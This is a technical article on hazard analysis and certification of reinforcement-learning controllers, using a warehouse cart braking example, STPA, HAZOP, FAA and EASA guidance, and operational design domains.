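# Hazard and Risk Modelling for Reinforcement-Learning Controllers

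## Learning controllers and what a certifier asks about them

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements, such as speed, distance or temperature, into commands for a brake, rudder or valve. Engineers have mostly written controllers by hand, as rules or equations. In reinforcement learning, they instead have a program learn a rule by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and score it on the results. The method suits problems too complex for anyone to write the rule by hand, and researchers have tried it on vehicles, energy systems and air traffic.

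Before a learned controller may run anything dangerous, somebody outside the development team has to approve it. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard definition of certification, in which an independent body gives written assurance that a product, service or process meets "specified requirements". This is difficult for a learned controller because nobody wrote the rule it follows, and so nobody wrote a detailed specification for that rule. Hazard and risk modelling has to fill that gap by describing where the controller will work, what it can do, which outcomes count as failures and how likely they are.

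### How a controller learns

The learned controller is called the agent. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (the measurements available to it), chooses an action, and then receives a reward, a number that scores what happened. The rule that maps observations to actions is called the policy, and it is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights over thousands of practice runs so that actions with good consequences become more likely.

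Developers normally do those practice runs in a simulator. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*: trial and error with a real vehicle can hurt people, and learning takes an enormous number of trials. They conclude that, for safety, the simulator has to reproduce the real dynamics and cover the conditions in which the machine will work. If an agent trains only in simulation, everything it learns about floors, for example, comes from simulated floors.

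Project Bluebird, a partnership of the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and the British air navigation company NATS, trained a research agent for air traffic control in a simulation of London's upper airspace. According to the case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, the agent observes a short list of numbers, such as the bearings and distances between aircraft, their vertical separation and how far each is from its route. Its actions are turns and changes of altitude. The reward combines safe separation, closeness to the planned route and a penalty for needless back-and-forth commands. The policy network is tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and roughly 8,320 adjustable parameters, but nobody can tell from those parameters why the agent recommends a left turn. The agent is still in simulation research, and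 the live-traffic trial in the case study is a scenario for the near future.

The mathematical form of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), commonly written as a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ):

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
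- r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes a reward count for less the further off it is.

"Markov" means that P depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still matters. For example, if brakes fade as they heat up, the state must include brake temperature. Real agents rarely receive the full state and instead get sensor readings, which may be incomplete or late.

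A policy π assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. Its value in a state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, for an agent that starts in s and follows π. Training searches for a policy with the highest value.

### A cart and a wall

For example, suppose a warehouse cart is driving straight towards a wall. Its state consists of the gap d to the wall, in metres, and its speed v, which never exceeds 2 m/s. At each time step of Δt = 0.1 s, the agent sets an acceleration a. The hardest braking available on a dry floor is b = 1 m/s². While the cart is moving, one step changes the speed to v + aΔt and the gap to d − vΔt − ½aΔt². These two formulas serve as P. They are deterministic, so each state and action has a single successor, with probability 1.

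Under full braking the cart stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed in that time is v/2, so it covers

v/b × v/2 = v²/(2b).

From 2 m/s that makes 2 seconds and 2 metres. From 1 m/s half a metre is enough.

The time step also matters, because at full speed the cart travels 0.2 m between decisions. If the gap is 2.1 m and the agent waits one step before braking, the gap shrinks to 1.9 m and the cart hits the wall at √(2² − 2 × 1 × 1.9), or about 0.45 m/s.

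Whether training removes such behaviour depends on the reward. Suppose the developers give the agent 1 extra point for a run in which it saves time by braking late, and deduct 100 points for touching the wall. Ignoring discounting, late braking increases the expected reward whenever it causes contact in fewer than one run in a hundred. An agent that has learned to maximise this reward may therefore keep hitting the wall once in every two hundred runs. Imrie and colleagues describe a common remedy, the constrained MDP, which adds a separate cost signal and keeps the expected total cost below a threshold. This makes the trade-off explicit, but the threshold limits an average, which can be low even if a rare run is very bad.

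### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. A certifier can examine a learned policy exactly as it will fly. If the developers later retrain it on data from service, the new version goes through safety assurance again. A policy that keeps learning changes continually, so nobody can qualify each version, and the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. Such a system may also adapt for the worse. The FAA treats assurance of such systems as a research topic and suggests that it may require new regulations, perhaps with recurrent certification.

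Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, sketched what a safety argument for continued learning would have to contain. It must show that the present configuration is safe, that each reconfiguration adds no new hazardous behaviour, and that the system can safely enter a fail-safe state where a safe reconfiguration is impossible. They do not specify what evidence would support these claims. The second is the hardest to support because it concerns behaviour that does not exist yet.

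Frozen policies are therefore the main subject from here on. Freezing a policy fixes the probability of each action in each state, but a developer who wants repeatable behaviour must also make the agent always take the most probable action. The environment can still change after the policy is frozen. Floors wear and traffic changes, so a policy that was adequate last year can become dangerous even though its weights are the same.

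### Loss, hazard, failure condition, risk

People use the words "loss" and "hazard" loosely, which harms an analysis. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, defines a loss as something the stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, an injury, damage or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some set of worst-case surrounding conditions. The handbook separates the two because designers control only the hazard. At a nuclear plant, the hazard is a release of radioactive material, which engineers can prevent. The loss of life also depends on the wind and the location of the nearest town, which they can't do much about.

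For the cart, the loss is a worker's crushed leg or a wrecked load. The hazard is a gap shorter than the stopping distance, d < v²/(2b). In that state, the cart will hit the wall whatever the agent does next, but it will injure someone only if someone is standing there. "Brake failure" would be a poor name for the hazard because it is only one possible cause, and the name would draw attention away from other ways the cart could approach the wall too fast.

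Bragg and Habli define a hazard more broadly, as a potential source of harm, such as a canister of high-pressure gas. By that definition the moving cart is itself a hazard. Leveson and Thomas deliberately exclude such cases. An aircraft in flight could have an accident, but they don't count flight as a hazard because aircraft are meant to fly. Their narrower definition is more useful for a controller because it picks out states that the agent should never enter, and one can search for those states.

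A failure condition is a hazardous outcome described precisely enough for a person or a program to check against a log or a simulation. For example, "the cart comes too close" is too vague to check, so the failure condition might be "the gap reaches zero while the speed is above zero." Risk combines how likely a failure condition is with how severe it is. If a cart makes contact once in 10,000 approaches, the risk is much larger at 2 m/s than at 0.45 m/s, because the cart carries about twenty times the energy.

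The safety case ties these together into an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the cart, the claim might be that on dry floors, at up to 2 m/s, contact occurs less often than the owner and the certifier have agreed to accept, with test logs and brake measurements as support. A safety case has to specify who accepts the risk and where the stated use ends.

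Civil aviation gives "failure condition" a narrower meaning. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines it as a condition that affects the airplane, its occupants or other people, and to which one or more failures or errors have contributed. The assessment takes account of the phase of flight, bad operating conditions and outside events such as bird strikes. The agency grades these conditions by severity into five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A slight rise in the crew's workload is minor. A condition that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane, is catastrophic. The more severe the condition, the less probable it must be. "Hazardous" here names the second most severe class, which can confuse readers from other fields.

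### Harm without a broken part

Classical safety analysis techniques identify possible failures. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each part of a system might fail and what would follow. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Analysts then assign a probability to each failure and combine the probabilities. This assumes, as Leveson and Thomas point out, that accidents come from failures and that failures are random events with a stable frequency, assumptions that are roughly accurate for valves and bearings.

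Software was already hard to fit into the scheme before anyone flew a neural network. Leveson and Thomas describe two accidents in which an FMEA would have had no broken part to list. In the first, Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded, which engineers could have expected but the software requirements omitted. The software treated the signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres up. In the second, an airliner touched down on a very wet runway. Its software blocked the thrust reversers until the wheels carried weight and were spinning, a sensible guard against their use in the air. The wheels aquaplaned, so the reversers stayed locked and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

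The cart in the earlier example brakes one step late and hits the wall, even though its distance sensor correctly reads 2.1 m, its brakes deliver their full 1 m/s², and its computer multiplies the weights correctly. An analyst still needs a probability for the box marked "policy". A frozen policy that always picks the most probable action will make the same mistake every time it receives the same observation. Any chance involved therefore lies in how often the cart gets into that state, and reliability handbooks don't list that frequency.

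Learning also makes it harder to trace requirements through a design. Designers normally break the requirements for an aircraft down into requirements for systems, and those into requirements for single items, and check each level against the one above. The FAA finds that this chain breaks at a learned component, because the lowest level of description is the network itself, perhaps thousands of weights doing simple arithmetic, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. FMEA is difficult to apply too, because the analyst may be unable to identify the anomalous behaviour that the method starts from. Tambon and colleagues note that a training process now extracts from data the rules that programmers used to write, so a specification has to cover the data and the training as well as the code.

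The older methods are still useful. A fault tree, for example, is a good way to analyse brake wear on the cart. Aviation's definitions are also broad enough to cover the late-braking policy, because the FAA counts a mistake in requirements or design as an error, and errors can cause a failure condition even when nothing has failed. Car makers have a standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a fault, although Tambon and colleagues found in it no strict criteria for the typical weaknesses of learned systems, such as inputs unlike the training data. The FAA expects its existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for learned AI, but it considers the guidance on how to show compliance inadequate. It proposes heavy stress testing of the component, followed by more tests at the system and aircraft levels.

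### The certifier's questions

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning only in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). That September, for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, it drew up questions about AI systems in general for early talks with applicants (EASA, 2026). The questions cover the system's intended task, the limits of its operational domain, what it should *not* do, and the risk it introduces. They also cover whether the evidence includes abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how anyone will notice when performance degrades in service. For a reinforcement-learning controller, the technical part can be reduced to five questions.

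- Where will it operate? The cart's owner has to declare floors, slopes, loads and lighting. The figure of 2 metres holds for a dry floor and for brakes that deliver 1 m/s².
- With what powers? An agent that may command 2 m/s can do harm that an agent limited to 1 m/s cannot. It also matters whether anything can overrule it, as a separate emergency brake might, or the human controller who approves each clearance in the air traffic scenario.
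- What counts as failure? For a simulated delivery vehicle, Imrie and colleagues set a limit of 20 time steps inside an unsafe zone. They argue that for such an agent one should judge whole sequences of steps, since it is hard to say of a single action in a single state whether it was safe.
- How often does it happen? A thousand clean runs in a simulator are evidence about the simulator first, and about the warehouse only as far as the two agree.
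- What happens in situations that training never covered? The air traffic agent learned from clean, complete data, whereas live radar can have gaps and flight plans can be out of date. The cart may one day meet a wet floor, where b is lower and 2 metres no longer suffice. If no simulated floor was ever wet, its policy will still produce a command there, and nothing in the training gives a reason to expect the right one.

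## Hazards: from losses to unsafe actions

The hard part of the analysis is thinking of conditions such as a wet floor before the cart does any damage, and engineers have several procedures that help them rely less on luck. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats an accident as a control problem in which a controller, human or machine, gave a command that was wrong for the situation or failed to give one that was needed. No component has to fail for this to happen, so STPA is a natural candidate for learned controllers.

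Leveson and Thomas divide the procedure into four steps. The analyst decides what to prevent, diagrams who controls what, lists the commands that could lead to a hazard, and works out how each command could come about.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

The system's stakeholders choose the losses. For the cart, these might be an injured person (L-1), damage to the cart or its load (L-2) and a delivery that never arrives (L-3). Without L-3, a cart that never moves would look close to perfect, because it would rarely cause injury or damage.

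Leveson and Thomas then give three criteria for a well-stated hazard:

- It describes a state or condition of the whole system. Faults in single components and states of the surroundings are possible causes, which the analyst looks for later.
- In some worst-case surroundings, it will lead to a loss.
- It is a state that the designers want to prevent. A state that the system has to enter to do its job does not qualify.

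Suppose an analyst writes down "the agent brakes unsafely on a wet floor". This sounds sensible, but it breaks the first criterion twice, since the agent is one component and the wet floor belongs to the surroundings. It also contains the word "unsafely". Leveson and Thomas warn against such words because the list of hazards has to define what "unsafe" means. The corrected version is the hazard already defined for the cart:

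*H-1: The gap between the cart and an obstacle is shorter than the cart's stopping distance. [L-1, L-2]*

This hazard is a state of the whole cart. It leads to an injury if somebody is standing in the way, and the cart never needs to enter that state to make a delivery. It is also broader than the first attempt, because it covers wet floors, worn brakes and overloaded carts without naming them. The example needs two more hazards. In H-2, the load slides or tips on the cart, which can lead to L-1 and L-2. In H-3, the cart does not reach its destination, which leads to L-3.

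Each hazard can be restated as a constraint that prevents it. For H-1, the cart must always keep a gap at least as long as its stopping distance. Leveson and Thomas add constraints for cases where prevention fails. If the gap becomes too short, something must detect this and limit the harm. They advise against naming a device at this stage, because an analyst who writes "fit a padded bumper" may stop looking for anything better.

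### Who controls what

The second step produces the control structure, a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. In the cart's diagram, a warehouse supervisor at the top sets routes and speed limits. The agent, below the supervisor, commands the motor and the brakes. Readings of gap and speed travel back up to the agent.

For each controller, the analyst also records a control algorithm, which is the rule for choosing commands, and a process model, which is the information the controller has about what it controls. The analyst uses each of the controller's responsibilities to identify the information it needs and the sensors that must supply it. In Leveson and Thomas's example, the responsibilities of the computer that operates an airliner's wheel brakes include pulsing the brakes during a skid. Its process model must therefore include whether the aircraft is skidding,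 which requires wheel-speed measurements.

The same reasoning is useful for the cart. The agent is responsible for keeping the gap longer than the stopping distance, which depends on how well the tyres grip the floor, but the agent receives no measurement of grip. An analyst can see this from the missing arrow in the diagram, without looking inside the neural network.

### Four ways to give an unsafe command

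An unsafe control action is one that, in a particular context and in worst-case surroundings, will lead to a hazard. Whether braking is safe, for example, depends on the context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways a command can be unsafe, and each has an example on the cart. The examples assume a dry floor, where a cart moving at 2 m/s has to start braking fully before the gap falls below 2 m.

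| How the command is unsafe | Example for the cart | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | At 2 m/s, with a gap of 2.1 m, the agent never brakes | H-1 |
| The controller gives it in the wrong context, or with the wrong strength or direction | At 2 m/s, with a gap of 2.05 m, the agent brakes at half strength | H-1 |
| | The agent brakes at full strength while carrying a tall, loose load | H-2 |
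| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | At 2 m/s, the agent starts to brake when the gap is already 1.9 m | H-1 |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | At 1 m/s, with a gap of 0.5 m, the agent releases the brakes for one step | H-1 |

Half-strength braking is unsafe because after one step the cart is still moving at 1.95 m/s and needs 1.90 m to stop, but the gap has shrunk to 1.85 m. With a tall load close to the wall, no action is safe, because H-1 requires full braking and H-2 forbids it. This conflict has to be prevented earlier, for example with a lower speed limit for tall loads.

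An analyst can turn these entries into constraints on the agent. For a cart at steady speed, the agent must begin full braking no later than the first step at which d < v²/(2b) + vΔt. The threshold is 2.2 m at 2 m/s and 0.6 m at 1 m/s. A program can check any log against this rule.

Two of the handbook's warnings matter especially for learned controllers. The context must describe the true state of the world, even if the controller's readings differ. An unsafe action stays on the list even if there is a safeguard such as an action filter (a separate mechanism that checks each command and may replace it), because in the worst case the safeguard doesn't work.

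### Why the agent would do that

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, explanations of how an unsafe action could occur or how a good command could go wrong on its way to the machine. The handbook lists possible causes. The controller may break down, its control algorithm may be flawed, or another controller may send it a bad instruction. The controller's process model may also be wrong because feedback is missing, late, false or misread. In the airliner example, the anti-skid function can briefly bring the wheel speed to zero. The brake computer may then register the aircraft as stopped and give no braking command while the aircraft is still rolling down the runway.

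An analyst might write down four scenarios in which the cart brakes too late, each with a different remedy. If the distance sensor reports a tenth of a second late, the cart needs a faster sensor. If the agent commands full braking in time but worn brakes deliver less, the cart needs better maintenance. If the training reward encouraged late braking, the reward needs to change. If the floor is wet and nothing in the agent's observations distinguishes it from a dry one, the cart needs a grip sensor or a lower speed limit. The main benefit of the fourth step is that it helps the analyst identify what to fix, which "brakes too late" alone does not.

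### A controller with nothing inside to draw

Analysts can write such scenarios for sensors and brakes because somebody designed those parts and knows how they work. They have much less to go on for the agent itself. In hand-written software, the process model may be a variable called "landed" and the control algorithm a few lines that use it, so an analyst can read both and ask what happens if the variable is wrong. A policy network has no variable called "floor is dry" that an analyst could examine in this way.

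In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners applied STPA to a hypothetical test flight in which a network trained by reinforcement learning steers a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. An action filter, which they call run time assurance, corrects commands that would bring the wingman too close to the lead or out of the permitted airspace. A monitor also switches control to an onboard safety pilot if the aircraft leaves a restricted range of speeds, angles and loads.

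The analysts listed five losses and six hazards. Four hazards concern the flight: too little separation, loss of control, leaving the permitted airspace, and manoeuvres violent enough to harm the pilot or the airframe. The other two are losing the recorded data and failing to carry out the planned operations. These count as hazards because a test flight that yields no data has to be flown again, which adds risk.

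Most of their findings concern the parts around the network. They found that the design needed extra feedback signals, for example to tell the pilot about faults in the network. The crew may also have to enter new airspace boundaries in flight, so the cockpit interface has to check that the aircraft isn't already too close to a new boundary for the filter to prevent a crossing. In another scenario, somebody turns the filter off and then on again when the aircraft is already too close to the lead. An engineer studying only the network would probably have missed these problems.

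The study covers the network in much less detail than the filter. Its tables list nine possible causes of an unsafe command from the filter, including a false position report, a mismatch of units and an angle of attack outside the range the designers planned for. They list only one cause of an unsafe command from the network, which is training that ignored safety constraints. Hobbs and colleagues propose training the network with penalties, with the filter switched on, or both. They describe the tables as work in progress, so the imbalance may have shrunk since. But the single cause doesn't cover a case that will worry a certifier, in which a network trained with all the right penalties still gives a bad command in some rare state.

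Hobbs and colleagues also assume in their plan that the pilots or the ground crew will detect any unforeseen condition, and that the pilots will then end the test. That assumption is reasonable with two people aboard the wingman, in daylight and clear weather, but it would not hold for an aircraft with nobody on board.

### Mission phases in place of the diagram

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the mission into phases as a substitute for the missing inner structure. They argue that an analyst can't examine every state and action of a network at once. The agent still trains on the whole mission with a single reward, to preserve any strategies that emerge from that training. Analysts then test it on each phase separately. They can identify the phases by looking at the sequence of the mission, by grouping states in which the network shows similar activity,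 or by asking experts.

The first step of STPA is unchanged, but analysts search for loss scenarios by experiment. They run the simulation under a systematic grid of disturbances (noisy or delayed sensors, a partly blocked view, sluggish actuators, wind or fog) and look for conditions associated with failures. They use the results to limit where the agent may operate and to change its training, then repeat the cycle.

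The worked example is a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. It may fly at up to 15 m/s, must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles and must deliver within 0.5 m of the target. The losses are death or injury, property damage, damage to the drone and mission failure. The three hazards are that the drone violates the minimum separation, fails to reach its destination, or fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. The analysts divided the mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They trained the agent for 20 million time steps and reported results only for obstacle avoidance.

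In that phase they treated "obstacle avoidance" as the control action and found four ways for it to be unsafe. The agent may not avoid an obstacle ahead, may swerve when there is none, may react too late, or may react too weakly. This is a looser use of "control action" than in the original method. An analyst can find a braking command in a log, but "obstacle avoidance" is the analysts' name for a stretch of behaviour, and somebody still has to decide which of the network's many small commands belong to it. The list of unsafe actions is therefore much like a list of ways to collide with an obstacle. Testers can use it to decide what to look for, but they learn little from it about what the network should have commanded at any given step.

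In the tests with one tree in the way, the agent succeeded in every run without wind and at 2.25 m/s, in 95% of runs at 4.5 m/s, in 55% at 9 m/s and in 40% at 18 m/s. With a cluster of three trees, it succeeded in 90% of runs even in still air. The flight paths in the 9 m/s wind showed the agent reacting too strongly as well as too weakly, a combination few analysts would have predicted from a diagram. Some failures at 18 m/s may not be due to the agent's policy, because that wind is faster than the drone's speed limit and perhaps no policy could have succeeded.

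From these results, Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the agent is safe to deploy where conditions closely match its training, with obstacles of constant size and wind of up to 4.5 m/s. One problem with that limit is that one run in twenty failed at 4.5 m/s. The paper lists a person's death as the first loss, yet gives no argument that a 95% success rate is good enough. With only 20 runs per test, the true rate could also be noticeably worse.

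The second problem is more serious. Even in the baseline runs, the easiest conditions tested, with one tree and no wind, the drone came closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 m. The paper counts these runs as successes because they didn't end in a loss. But violating the minimum separation is the first hazard the study defines in step one, and keeping that separation is its first constraint. The 100% success rate measures how often the drone got past the tree. The relevant figure for an operating limit would be how often it did so without entering the hazard, which the paper doesn't report.

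An earlier slide presentation, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), states that the drone maintained the minimum separation in the baseline condition, but the later and more detailed paper contradicts this. The slides also report that training with wind, which the paper leaves for future work, raised success from 55% to 95%. If that result is correct, it's the best evidence that the cycle of analysis and retraining works, but the slides don't show how often the retrained drone came closer than the minimum separation.

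Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to define the phases by hand. The tests find correlations between conditions and failures, but the causes inside the network remain largely unknown. They also acknowledge that thorough testing takes a lot of computing power, that a real forest may differ from the simulated one, and that the tests may not find every loss scenario.

### An agent that searches for loss scenarios

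*STPA-RL* (Chang, Kwon and Kwon, 2024) has a confusingly similar name, but it uses reinforcement learning to analyse an ordinary system rather than analysing a learned controller that will go into service. It trains an agent to help with the fourth step of STPA, in which analysts normally think up loss scenarios by hand.

Their example is the screen doors on a railway platform. The model has four door positions, three train states (stopped, ready to depart, moving) and an obstacle sensor that either detects something or doesn't. That makes 24 states and, with two possible commands (open and close), 48 combinations, half of which count as hazardous. Human analysts first identified four hazards and 11 unsafe control actions. An agent then trained for 1,000 episodes, with rewards for safe commands and penalties for unsafe ones. In 1,000 further test episodes, the researchers recorded each path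 that ended in a hazard and treated the steps just before the hazard as a loss scenario.

They obtained 38 loss scenarios in this way. The most frequent hazard, with 38% of the total, was a door that stays open as the train prepares to leave. In one of the sample states that the paper lists, with the door fully open, the train ready and no obstacle, the agent chose "open" 52% of the time. (The paper assigns this case to the hazard of doors opening on a running train, but by its own definitions it belongs to the doors that fail to close before departure.)

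These percentages describe how often a partly trained agent made mistakes in a simulation. Chang, Kwon and Kwon suggest using them to set priorities, but the percentages are not risk estimates for a real door controller, which follows different rules and would make different mistakes. The paths are more useful than their frequencies because they show an engineer the sequence of events in which a wrong command becomes possible.

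The search also depends on the analysts' model. Their reward rule favours "open" whenever the sensor detects an obstacle, even if the train is moving. A door that opens on a moving train is the first hazard on their list, but the model treats it as safe when something is in the doorway, so the search can't report it.

In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2013) found a similar conflict when he analysed train doors by hand. If there is a fire on a moving train, opening the doors is dangerous, but so is keeping them shut. He left the designers to resolve the conflict elsewhere, for instance by letting passengers escape into the next carriage while the train brakes. A reward function also resolves such conflicts, but only implicitly, so nobody may notice which action it favours.

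### HAZOP and failure mode analysis

Many industries already use other methods, and a certifier may well ask for them. One of these is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which Imperial Chemical Industries developed in the 1960s. A team goes through a finished design and combines each parameter, such as flow or pressure, with guidewords such as "none", "more", "less" and "reverse". The team then considers whether each deviation would be dangerous and what might cause it. Thomas praises the method because it is simple and can find causes other than broken parts.

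If a team applies the guidewords to the cart's braking command, adding "early" and "late" as software versions of HAZOP do, the result looks much like the table of unsafe actions above. However, the team can only identify a deviation if the intended behaviour is specified. Drawings specify the intended flow in a pipe, but nobody wrote down how the cart's agent should brake in each state. The nearest thing to a written intention is the reward, and an agent that brakes late because that earns more reward isn't deviating from that intention. The team would first need a rule such as "begin full braking at 2.2 m", which STPA provides a way to derive. Thomas also notes that HAZOP depends on the team's understanding of how the software behaves, which is limited for a neural network.

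Failure modes and effects analysis is even harder to apply to the agent. Senczyszyn and colleagues point out that it relies on modules, such as perception, route planning and motor control, that engineers can examine separately. A network that turns sensor readings directly into commands has no such modules. The method is still the obvious choice for the hardware around the agent. It would identify failures such as a distance sensor dropping out or a brake fading, which an STPA analyst could add directly to the loss scenarios.

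Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found, plus many more, at lower cost. They developed the method, and they refer readers to MIT's STPA workshops for information on the comparisons. Even if their claim is too strong, STPA is worth using on learned controllers because it can start from the commands an agent gives, without a list of parts that might break.

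### Can anyone show that the list is complete?

An objection to all these methods is that a certifier can examine every hazard on a list and still know nothing about those left off it. If no method can show that its list is complete, an analysis that looks thorough might give people more confidence than it deserves.

Leveson and Thomas do claim that one part of STPA, its list of four ways a command can be unsafe, is "provably complete". This is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But this list supplies only the row headings of the table. The contexts in the cells are what matter for the cart, and an analyst can fill in all four rows without considering a wet floor.

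Thomas's thesis also gives a systematic way to list contexts. The analyst breaks the context down into variables, gives each variable a few values, and goes through all the combinations. To decide when a train door may open, Thomas combines whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency and whether the train is at a platform. For a steam valve in a nuclear power plant, four conditions with two values each give a table of 16 rows. Such a table covers every combination of the chosen variables, but the analyst can still leave out a variable that matters. A table for the cart with columns for gap, speed and load could have a correct verdict in every row and still omit floor grip.

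The tables also grow quickly. Ten variables with four values each produce more than a million rows for a single command. Thomas acknowledges that his procedure is brute force and proposes software to generate and simplify the tables. If the agent receives continuous readings, the analyst must also choose how to divide them into ranges, and the boundary between safe and dangerous values may fall inside a range.

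Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for loss scenarios as well, partly so that reviewers can check them for completeness. This seems the right aim. A reviewer can notice that grip is missing much more easily from a list of variables than from an unstructured set of brainstormed concerns, though the reviewer still has to think of grip.

Experiments help in a different way, by revealing behaviour that nobody had to predict. The tests showed that the drone reacted both too strongly and too weakly in the wind. But they included wind only because somebody had put it on the grid. Similarly, the platform-door agent could explore only the 24 states that the analysts had given it.

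The best reply to the objection, in my absence of any proof, would be to lower what completeness has to cover.

H-1 is a single condition that may have endless causes. It holds whenever the cart is moving too fast for the gap, whether because of a wet floor, a worn brake or something nobody has imagined. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards for a whole system, and people can check a list of that length far more reliably than a list of causes. An action filter that keeps the cart out of H-1 would not need information about the cause.

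This reply is strong, but it overlooks how H-1 is checked. A filter or test program has to calculate the stopping distance, v²/(2b), which requires a value for the braking deceleration, b. Suppose water on the floor halves b from 1 m/s² to 0.5 m/s². At 2 m/s the cart now needs 4 m to stop. If the gap is 3 m, the cart is already in the hazardous state, but a check that still uses the dry value shows a metre to spare. The check therefore misses a state that the wording of H-1 covers. An assessor can look for such errors by asking what could change each quantity in a hazard's definition, and how the machine would detect the change.

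## The environment: where the agent operates and how that world responds

The braking deceleration b, which misled the check on H-1, belongs to the cart's environment. Engineers use that word for at least three things, and each can be right while another is wrong:

- The ODD is the set of conditions in which the developers declare that the agent will work. For the cart, these might be level, dry floors, loads of up to 200 kg and speeds of up to 2 m/s.
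- The environment model is the rule by which the world responds to the agent. Here it consists of the two formulas for gap and speed, with b = 1 m/s².
- The starting states and disturbances are what the developers put into the practice runs. Perhaps every run starts with the cart at rest, 10 m from the wall, with nobody in the aisle.

Suppose a fully loaded cart brakes at 0.8 m/s², but the simulator uses 1 m/s² for every load. The operational design domain (ODD) correctly includes 200 kg loads on dry floors, since the owner wants to carry them, so the error is in the simulator's model. From 2 m/s, the loaded cart needs 2.5 m to stop. If the agent has learned to start braking 2.2 m from a wall, the cart hits the wall at √(2² − 2 × 0.8 × 2.2), or about 0.69 m/s.

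The ODD could also be wrong even if the simulator is accurate for every dry floor. Somebody may have declared "warehouse floors" and forgotten that rain blows into the loading bay, so the ODD includes a wet floor that the simulator never reproduced.

Even if the declaration and the formulas are correct, the training runs can be a poor match for the work. In service, staff may load the cart half a metre from a shelf and send it off. In training, the agent encountered short gaps to a shelf only while braking at the end of a long approach, and never had to pull away from one.

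An assessor can check the operational design domain (ODD) by walking through the warehouse, the model by measuring how the cart stops, and the starting states by reading the training logs. The ODD declaration matters most for the assurance paperwork, because EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain. If the declaration doesn't match the warehouse, the evidence may not apply there.

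### The whole system and its learned part

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system should function as intended, and "operational design domain" (ODD) for the conditions of the learned part alone. Car makers use ODD for the whole vehicle, so an engineer who moves from cars to aircraft can easily misread a specification.

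The ODD needs finer detail than the operational domain because developers use it to select training data and to monitor inputs in service. The cart's operational domain covers people, shelves and lighting. The agent receives only a gap and a speed, so lighting matters to it only if poor light disturbs the distance sensor. The ODD also needs entries for the sensor's error and delay, which don't belong in a description of the warehouse. EASA's examples of ODD entries are the brightness of a camera image and blur from vibration.

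An ODD range is often narrower than the corresponding range for the system, because the developers restrict the learned part to conditions in which it performs well enough. In rare cases it may be wider. For example, a developer might train the cart's agent at up to 2.5 m/s to improve its behaviour at 2 m/s. Ranges can also depend on one another, so the speed limit may be 1 m/s for a cart with a tall load and 2 m/s for any other cart.

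EASA also distinguishes two ways for an input to fall outside the ODD. An outlier lies outside the range of at least one listed parameter, such as a speed of 3 m/s. A novelty lies within every listed range, but would fall outside the ODD if the developers had included a parameter they missed. The wet floor is a novelty if nobody listed grip. A program can detect outliers, but not novelties, by comparing inputs with the listed limits.

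Under EASA's definition, the ODD gives each parameter a distribution as well as a range. The distribution is awkward for reinforcement learning because the agent partly creates its own data. The 2024 guidance on learned parts covered only methods that learn from a data set, where a developer can count how often each value occurs. A cart that brakes early rarely encounters a short gap at high speed, but if the developers retrain it to brake later, it will encounter such gaps more often in the same warehouse.

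It therefore seems best to declare distributions only for things the agent doesn't control, such as floors, loads, starting positions and people's movements. Developers then have to measure how often the states themselves occur, and repeat the measurement for each frozen policy.

### Deriving one table from the other

EASA asks developers to trace the parameters of the ODD back to the operational domain but doesn't prescribe a method. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose one from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). It has five steps:

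1. Describe who will use the system and for what, including scenarios in which it is outside its intended conditions.
2. Write the operational domain as a table. Its rows cover fixed surroundings, weather and connectivity, and moving things, and each row includes or excludes a condition.
3. Break the system down into functions and mark those that a learned part performs.
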